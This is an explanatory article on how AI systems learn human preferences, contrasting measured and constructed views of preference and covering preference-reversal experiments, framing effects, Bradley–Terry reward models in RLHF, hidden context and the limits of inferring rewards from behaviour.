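# Learning human values from AI interaction: measured and constructed preferences

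## Two views of what a preference is

Learning human values from AI interaction means working out what people want and care about from what they choose, rate and say when they interact with an AI system. A system that advises someone or acts for them needs this knowledge because an instruction to be helpful does not specify what would help that particular person. Researchers disagree about whether people's preferences exist before the system asks about them. Some think they do, so the system only has to measure them, with some error. Others, drawing on experimental psychology, think people form many of their preferences while being asked about them, so the system's questions help shape the answers.

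Suppose a woman is offered a better-paid job in another city, away from her family, and she talks the decision over with an AI assistant. The assistant could ask her which option she prefers, have her score each one out of ten, or ask how much higher the salary would have to be before she would leave. It could also let her talk and infer her preference from what she says. If her preference already exists, all of these methods should give roughly the same answer.

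### Basic terms

A preference is a judgement that one option is better than another for a given person or purpose. For example, the woman would rather stay than go. A value, such as security or independence, is broader, lasts longer and guides many preferences. The woman may value both security and independence, and they may favour different choices here, so an assistant cannot tell from her values alone what she would choose.

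A preference scale assigns each option a number, which economists call its utility, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. On an ordinal scale only the order counts, so if staying scores 2 and going scores 1, changing the 2 to 200 adds no information. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, define such a scale as a function *u* for which a person prefers A to B whenever *u*(A) > *u*(B). The scale requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. On an interval scale the sizes of the gaps matter too, as on a thermometer. If staying scores 6, going scores 4, and going with free flights home scores 5, then the flights close half the gap. An assistant that has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss needs the gaps as well as the order.

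Elicitation is any procedure that draws preferences or values out of a person, whether by choices, ratings, surveys or conversation. In value learning, an AI system infers those preferences or values from the results. The best-known method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid annotators mark the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score any reply. This training often uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to an assumption from economics that an observer can infer what people value by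 watching what they do.

### The measured view

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980, reprinted in 1988), called it an "article of faith" among students of choice that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things are. On this view, people may never have put these opinions into numbers or even words, but careful questioning can bring them out. The elicitation procedure directs attention to a question without influencing the answer.

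In economics, this view goes back to revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Economists at the time explained demand by assuming that consumers maximise utility, but they had no reliable way to measure it. Samuelson started from purchases instead. If a shopper can afford both basket *a* and basket *b* and buys *a*, she reveals a preference for *a*. As long as her preferences stay the same, she should never buy *b* when she can also afford *a*. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of prices and purchases contains no cycle, such as revealed preferences for *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, then there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. If the record does contain a cycle, then (ties aside) no such function exists.

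Afriat's theorem shows when a scale can reproduce someone's behaviour, but not whether the person consulted anything like that scale. Critics of revealed preference have raised two further difficulties. First, purchases happen at different times, so the method has to assume that the shopper's scale stays the same between them, and a reasonable change of mind looks the same in the record as an inconsistency. Second, an observer rarely sees which alternatives the person was weighing. If the woman turns the job down, the reason may be her family, the city, or the hope of a better offer in spring.

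The measured view has a consequence that experimenters can test. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares preference with weight. One can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each in turn on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. The equivalent requirement for preferences is invariance. Description invariance means that a person's order of preference does not depend on how the options are worded, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on how the person is asked. According to Tversky and Kahneman, invariance is so basic that theorists usually assume it tacitly instead of stating it as an axiom. Slovic points out that without it, nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of utility.

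### The constructed view

Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had applied to preferences in 1990. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Psychologists who side with the third umpire believe that people facing a hard choice work out their preference on the spot instead of reading it off a master list in their heads. People do this perhaps by starting from a convenient number and adjusting it, or by going with whichever attribute seems most important and ignoring small differences.

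Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a continuum. Groceries are at one end, because people buy them so often that prices reflect their preferences fairly well. Appliances, cars and homes are further along. Things like clean air and wilderness are at the far end. They have no market, and people may value them strongly without having a monetary value in mind.

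In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write that people construct specific preferences from more basic values, and look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. The woman with the job offer may be sure that her family matters to her and still have no idea how much money a year it would take to make her leave.

Gregory and colleagues recount a 1979 experiment in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple or fraction of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the two groups gave nearly identical multipliers. A death from alcohol averaged 0.91 of the larger standard and 0.89 of the smaller one, and the correlation between the groups across all the causes was 0.94. The groups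 largely agreed on which deaths were worse, yet the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about a hundred. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, but they read the result as a sign that the respondents had no monetary value in mind to report.

### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence against procedure invariance comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payout over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

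In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, without gambling. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If both answers come from one scale, people should ask more for the bet they chose. Over the six pairs in the main analysis, the students chose the safe bet 51% of the time. When they did, they usually priced the long shot higher, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. Reversals in the opposite direction were rare, and 144 students never made one. The students also rated the strength of each preference as they chose. The ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the rest, so the students were not indifferent between the bets.

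Careless answers could in principle produce reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness would look like. Suppose each person has a true order, and sometimes misreports it, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. Then sort the answers into four shares:

- *a*: chose the safe bet and priced it higher
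- *b*: chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher
- *c*: chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher
- *d*: chose the long shot and priced it higher

The error rates cancel out, which leaves

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

In the first experiment, the right-hand side comes to 0.295. The product *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits, and the two later experiments also gave impossible values. Even at *p* = 0.5, where the model comes closest to fitting, *b* and *c* should be equal, but the observed shares were 42.5% and 3.1%. These results rule out random slips as the explanation, but there could still be a true scale that one of the two questions measures with a consistent bias.

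The second experiment used 49 pairs and asked for buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices. Reversals became less frequent, but 46 of the 66 people analysed still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind. The larger set of bets also showed that choices and prices depended on different features. The difference in possible losses correlated 0.82 with how many people chose the safe bet, but had no similar correlation with their prices. The ratio of possible winnings correlated 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, and −0.03 with choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the bets attribute by attribute.

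In the third experiment, the researchers trained 14 men individually, reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round, and had them play the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Six made the predicted reversal at every opportunity and five made it sometimes. An experimenter then pressed these eleven to change their answers, if necessary by explaining how he could use them as a "money pump". He could sell them the long shot at the price they had set, swap it for the safe bet they said they would rather play, and buy the safe bet back at the lower price they had set for it, which would leave him with both bets and a profit. Six men revised an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after hearing about the pump. Two refused and insisted that both sets of answers reflected their true feelings. One participant said his assessment of the long shot had changed "because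 it wasn't being compared with something".

The effect proved hard to remove. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. By Slovic's account, 87% of those who chose the safe bet in a typical pair asked a higher price for the long shot. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, and designed their study to address them, but still found reversals. In the 1990s two teams of economists eliminated reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A defender of the measured view can say that practice uncovered people's real preferences, but it is equally possible that the market taught them to be consistent. The woman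 with one job offer gets no repetition or feedback, so the answers people give without practice are the relevant ones for her.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman investigated what caused the reversals. A reversal might mean that people's preferences are circular, or that people rank the bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. To tell these apart, they also had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between the two prices. Someone who priced the long shot above that sum but chose the cash over the bet had overpriced it. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals were circular and that overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds. He adds that "overpriced" describes only the direction in which pricing and choice disagree. The experiment doesn't show that the choices were the true preferences and the prices were mistaken.

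Reversals do not depend on risk either. In a study of road safety that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for saving more lives. An assistant that asks the woman to choose, and then asks what salary would make the two lives equal to her, is asking much the same pair of questions. Judging by these results, her choice may well favour whichever consideration she thinks most important, and her salary answer may give more weight to money.

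### Framing effects

Description invariance fails as well. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, gave people statistics on two treatments for lung cancer, and Tversky and Kahneman reprint the wording. One group read how many patients out of 100 survive:

| | Through treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
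| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Another group read the same facts stated as deaths. With surgery, 10 patients die during or just after the operation, 32 within a year and 66 within five years. The figures for radiation are 0, 23 and 78.

Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems a bigger benefit than raising the immediate survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients.

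Different people read each version, so the study did not observe anyone changing their answer. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a quarter of the participants would have answered differently had they read the other version. It is also hard to say which version someone measuring preferences should use, because both are accurate and neither has a better claim to be neutral. An assistant describing the job offer has the same problem, because it must choose some wording, and it can say either that she would lose evenings with her family by moving or that she would lose income by refusing.

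### Archaeology and architecture

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares one view of measuring preferences to archaeology, which uncovers what is already there, and the other to architecture, which builds something, well or badly. Payne and his colleagues thought architecture was the closer comparison and proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults that can arise as people construct an answer. Gregory and colleagues had drawn the same contrast some years earlier, when they argued that surveys on the monetary value of nature should help respondents build "a defensible expression of value".

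Payne and colleagues add that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. In an example from Gregory and colleagues, a survey meant to predict a public vote should include everything that will sway the voters. A survey meant to value a damaged habitat for a court should exclude anger at the company that caused the spill, if the law treats blame as irrelevant to the value. Similarly, an assistant forecasting whether the woman will take the job should allow for the tiredness and flattery that may affect her on the day. If it is helping her reach a decision she can stand by, it has reason to help her set them aside.

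The idea that the questioner should openly help people form their preferences goes back to the earliest papers on the subject. Fischhoff and his co-authors warned that when people do not know what they want, the questioning procedure can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or make a vague opinion look clear and extreme. In *Poorly Thought-Out Values* (reissued in 2019), the same three psychologists went further. They argued that on complex and unfamiliar questions there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the questioner admits to helping the respondent create and express values. They did not promise that it would work, since even great care might leave basic inconsistencies in place. The philosopher Douglas MacLean applied this idea to medicine. As Slovic summarises his argument, if a doctor who explains the options is also helping to construct the patient's preference,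 the doctor should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for doing this.

### What alignment research assumes

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, has mostly treated preferences as things that already exist and can be measured. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment, and two team members reviewed each one using a list of questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences to represent values, while 9% used principles instead. About 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

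Smart and colleagues found that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable, meaning that they assumed researchers could record values as data with negligible loss of precision. Of the study's figures, this one is closest to the measured view. The annotators agreed on this question 89% of the time, and on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles 86% of the time. They agreed on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight.

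All four starting papers also belong to the tradition that trains models on human feedback, so the sample leans towards papers that rely on preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already named this outlook "preferentist" and criticised it in 2024. But a developer can train on comparisons without believing that they reveal anything permanent. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", one of the four starting papers, says that its procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own annotators and researchers, and does not claim to have captured human values more broadly. If annotators like these compared two replies to the woman with the job offer, the reward model would learn which reply they thought better, but the data would not include her own preference between the job and her family.

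## Fitting a preference scale to choices

On the measured view, choices reflect an existing preference scale, with some error. To recover the scale, a researcher has to assume something about the error. The Bradley–Terry model expresses that assumption in one short formula, so developers usually start from it when they train a reward model.

### Choice as a noisy comparison

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that each option has a true strength, which a person perceives with a random error. Someone comparing two options picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. The person usually picks the truly stronger option, but the errors can reverse the order when the two are close. How often a person picks A over B is therefore evidence of how far apart their strengths are. Economists call such models random utility models.

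Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model results from a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, and its formula is simpler. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the two scale values, then

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*u*(B) − *u*(A))).

Two options with equal values each win half the time. The higher-valued option wins 73% of the time when the gap in value is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

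*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each error curve has a psychological argument behind it. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its errors will be roughly normal, as Thurstone assumed, whereas if it is the strongest of those stimuli, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. In practice the two models usually give very similar results.

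Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. His choice axiom states that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that critics find this too restrictive, and cite the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. If an identical blue bus starts running on the same route, the axiom implies that the commuter will drive only one time in three, although nothing about driving has changed.

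### From choices to a reward model

Developers build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, so that the model outputs a single score for a prompt and reply instead of words. They then train the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Training minimises the average penalty, −log *P*(chosen over rejected). If the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the predicted probability is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard recipe and describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

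In the classical model, each option has a separate number, like a chess player's rating. A reward model instead computes the number from a reply's text, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to reward learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between the options grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people still make some mistakes when the better option is obvious, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under this assumption, the predicted probability that someone chooses the better clip can never exceed 95%.

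### A worked example

Suppose annotators compare three replies to the woman with the job offer. Reply A beats reply B in 75% of choices, and B beats C in 75%. Under the formula, the gap between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are 3 to 1 in both comparisons, so each gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is the sum, about 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of choices. Thurstone's normal errors would give 91%, and Christiano's allowance for random answers would give 88%.

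Suppose A beats C in only 60% of observed choices. This could be chance if there are few comparisons. Even if the true rate were 75%, A would win 12 or fewer of 20 comparisons about one time in ten. But chance is not a plausible explanation for 120 wins out of 200.

A different error curve would not help either. Fang and colleagues describe a property shared by a wide family of models in which choice depends on the gap between two scale values. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, here 75%. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no model in this family can reproduce the three percentages, although an ordinal scale is still possible because the order A, B, C agrees with every majority.

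Fitting the model to these choices still produces a score for each reply. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scale puts neighboring replies about 0.49 apart. It predicts that A beats B in 62% of choices, B beats C in 62% and A beats C in 73%, and all three predictions are wrong by more than ten percentage points. When the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fit depends only on how many comparisons each reply wins in total. Choices that followed the formula exactly could have the same totals and produce the same scale, so a developer who looks only at the scores would not notice the problem.

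If the choices form a cycle, in which reply A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, even an ordinal scale cannot represent them. If the three preferences are equally strong, the fitted scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. One reply may win because it is kinder, another because it is more accurate, and a third because it is shorter.

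Both results can occur even when every annotator has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake. In a group of 20, twelve annotators could rank the replies A > B > C, three C > A > B, three B > C > A, and two C > B > A. Then 15 prefer A to B, 15 prefer B to C, and 12 prefer A to C, which gives the 75%, 75% and 60% of the example. Three annotators with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B are enough to produce a cycle.

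### What training recovers when the formula is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So in the example above, if annotators hardly ever compared A with C, the fitted gaps would be close to 1.10 each and the model would predict about 90% for A over C, although the true figure is 60%. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues prove more generally that when the formula cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which replies the developers sampled.

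A good fit is weaker evidence for the measured view than it looks. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing replies to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. For example, a developer could take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without asking anyone which reply they preferred, and the data would still fit exactly. Each reply's score would measure how much more likely the strong model was to write it than the weak one. A researcher therefore has to check where the pairs came from before concluding that the scores describe a person's preferences.

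### What the numbers leave open

Even if the formula is exactly right, choices do not determine the scale's zero point, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 make the same predictions as 102.2, 101.1 and 100. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) therefore sets the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that replies written by its annotators average zero. A positive score from such a model does not mean that a reply is good. Likewise, if the woman prefers staying to going, her choice does not show whether she likes staying or only dislikes it less than going.

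The comparisons also have to connect all the options. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, their choices place no limit on the distance between the two pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about reward models: the scores of two replies can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons connect them. Annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt, so comparing the score of a reply about jobs with that of a reply about surgery relies on the network having generalised correctly.

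The size of the gaps is uncertain in another way. Suppose a number β measures how closely a person's choices track the scale, so that

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*u*(A) − *u*(B)))).

Doubling every gap and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1, so it measures gaps in units of the person's own noise. If the woman chooses to stay in 75% of similar questions, she may care a great deal but answer carelessly, or care only a little but answer with moderate attention. If she chooses to stay every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, however mild her preference is.

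An assistant that needs to know the gaps between options on a preference scale, as well as their order, can mistake consistent choices for strong preferences. *ResponseRank* uses extra information to rank comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be. This can improve estimates of the gaps from limited data, although the scale's zero point remains arbitrary. Any such method needs an assumption about how the extra information relates to strength of preference.

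### Choices made for unrecorded reasons

Each of the 20 annotators with fixed rankings had an ordinal scale, but the data did not record who made which choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator was following. They prove that fitting one scale to choices affected by hidden context amounts to applying a voting rule called the Borda count.

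In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. In preference data, an option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over each of the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each option any score. Under these conditions, one option gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This is because the best-fitting scale correctly predicts each option's total wins, and when all options face the same opponents equally often, an option with more wins must have a higher score.

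A numerical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Suppose ten people compare three kinds of reply to a question about a job offer, and the replies are worth this much to them:

| | Detailed budget | Pros and cons | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One person | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Comparisons won, out of 20 | 12 | 13 | 5 |

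The budget has by far the highest average value, and six people out of ten prefer it to each of the other replies. But the fitted scale ranks the list of pros and cons first, because nine out of ten prefer the list to encouragement. Without encouragement in the comparisons, the budget would come first, so the order of the top two replies depends on whether the data include a third, unpopular one.

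People can also exploit this. If two of the six who like the budget best pretended to prefer encouragement to the list, the list would win only 11 comparisons and the budget would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Their other example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The information slightly annoys them but greatly helps the few who need it. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave it out, even if including it would have a higher average value.

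Averages would avoid that result, but they require everyone's values to be on a common scale, so that a 10 for one person means as much as a 10 for another. Comparisons alone are not enough to recover such averages. Suppose half the users gain 3 from a piece of information and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average loss is 1. The choices split evenly in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine whether the information is worth including on average.

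Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single fitted scale ranks options in the order of their average values if the unrecorded influences add independent noise with the same distribution to every option, and a further mild condition holds. The measured view normally assumes this kind of noise. The example in the table doesn't meet the noise condition, because people disagree far more about the budget than about encouragement.

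The theorem also applies when the hidden context is one person's changing state of mind. If the woman thinks about her family when answering one question and about money when answering another, the record leaves out what she was thinking about. On the constructed view, this is the normal case. A scale fitted to her answers would then be a Borda count over her own states of mind, and its ranking of the options would depend on how often the questions happened to bring up each state.

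Developers can look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that learn a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. They used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it, because the prompts would otherwise have revealed which standard applied. They tested the models on pairs of safe and harmful replies to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% when trained only on harmlessness judgements. Ranking replies by the low end of their spread cut the rate to 13.4% in the best case, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

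A wide spread shows that something is missing but not what it is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices from an anonymous pool cannot reveal what types of annotator are in it. For example, suppose that ten of the 20 annotators above instead ranked the replies A, B, C; four ranked them B, C, A; four ranked them C, A, B; one ranked them A, C, B; and one ranked them B, A, C. The totals for every pair would be the same, but nobody would hold the ranking C, B, A, which two people held in the original group. To tell the groups apart, a developer would have to ask for rankings of three or more replies, or record who made each choice.

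### Behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is a numerical score for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, but to make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

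Even then, any reward at all is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. Suppose the woman turns down the job, and makes similar choices all her life. Here are three explanations:

- She wants to be near her family, and she is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to be far from her family, and she is perfectly bad at getting what she wants, so she always does the opposite of what would serve her.
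- She wants nothing in particular and has a fixed habit of doing what she does in each situation.

All three predict the same actions. In general, if a planner *p* and a reward *R* produce some behaviour, reversing both produces it too, because the two reversals cancel out. Likewise, turning the scale upside down in the Bradley–Terry formula and making β negative leaves every probability unchanged, so only the assumption that β is positive puts the preferred option at the top.

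This problem is worse than an arbitrary zero point, which doesn't change the order of the options. An assistant that picked the wrong explanation could work hard to move the woman away from her family. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does on her behalf, there is a possible reward under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible course of action would.

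#### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they often prefer the simplest. To test whether the first explanation of the woman's behaviour is simpler than the other two, as may seem obvious, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward can generate the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one extra step. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The fixed habit is that description plus a reward of zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. So is a planner that always takes the most rewarding action, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.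 Reversing both a planner and its reward takes only a couple of extra instructions, so a sensible account of the woman and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account is longer than these trivial ones, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Their example is anchoring research, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so an account that settles this contains information that is not in the behaviour.

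This last step is a conjecture backed by informal arguments, and it is the weakest part of the case. Even if the shortest description of a person's behaviour includes their real wants and biases, the realistic account would only tie with the trivial ones, and its mirror image would still be just as simple.

The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

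#### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. For example, people assume that others choose what they prefer more often than not, and that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

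One suggestion is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as at the decision itself. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better than hers. The action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are opposite. An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the observer would need to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. Most people could decide between the explanations by watching Alice play on other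 nights, because they would apply their usual assumptions about human beings.

Other researchers have tried to build the assumptions into their systems. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose models include specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer a person's biases and preferences together. A later approach starts by assuming that people are close to rational, with some noise, and then adjusts the planner to fit what they do. A system can also learn a planner from tasks in which it already knows what people want, and then apply it to other tasks. This depends on the further assumption that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings.

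*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that a system can deduce a person's preferences if it knows both their behaviour and their irrationality. This works only if the person's behaviour depends on their preferences, since a fixed habit would be the same whatever they wanted. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that short-sighted planning can even help a system that models it correctly to infer preferences, because people with different preferences then act more differently from one another.

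In Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments, people often chose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. A model that gives more weight to choices will infer that such a person prefers the safe bet, while a model that gives more weight to prices will infer a preference for the risky bet.

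## Testing whether answers reflect a stable preference

A fitted scale gives every option a score, even if the people who made the choices had no preference among the options. To find out whether they had one, a researcher has to question the same people more than once and compare their answers. If the woman with the job offer has a settled preference for staying, she should choose staying again next week, when the question is worded differently, and when the two options are in the opposite order. Survey researchers and psychologists have developed several tests based on this idea, and each can miss problems that another would find.

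### Repeating the question later

The simplest test is to ask the same question again once people have had time to forget their answer. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

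The answers did not look like gradual changes of opinion, although two years is long enough for people to change their minds. If opinions drifted, answers given four years apart should match less well than answers given two years apart, but Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. He concluded that some people have a firm opinion and always give the same answer, while others have no opinion and answer at random because an interviewer has asked. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, on which Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, and he thought a few people really were changing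 their minds on those.

A person with no opinion can still pass the test by luck. Suppose 30% of people have a firm opinion and 70% answer by flipping a coin. Half the coin-flippers repeat their answer, so 65% of all people do, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. Over three interviews, a quarter of the coin-flippers give the same answer every time, and they make up more than a third of everyone who does.

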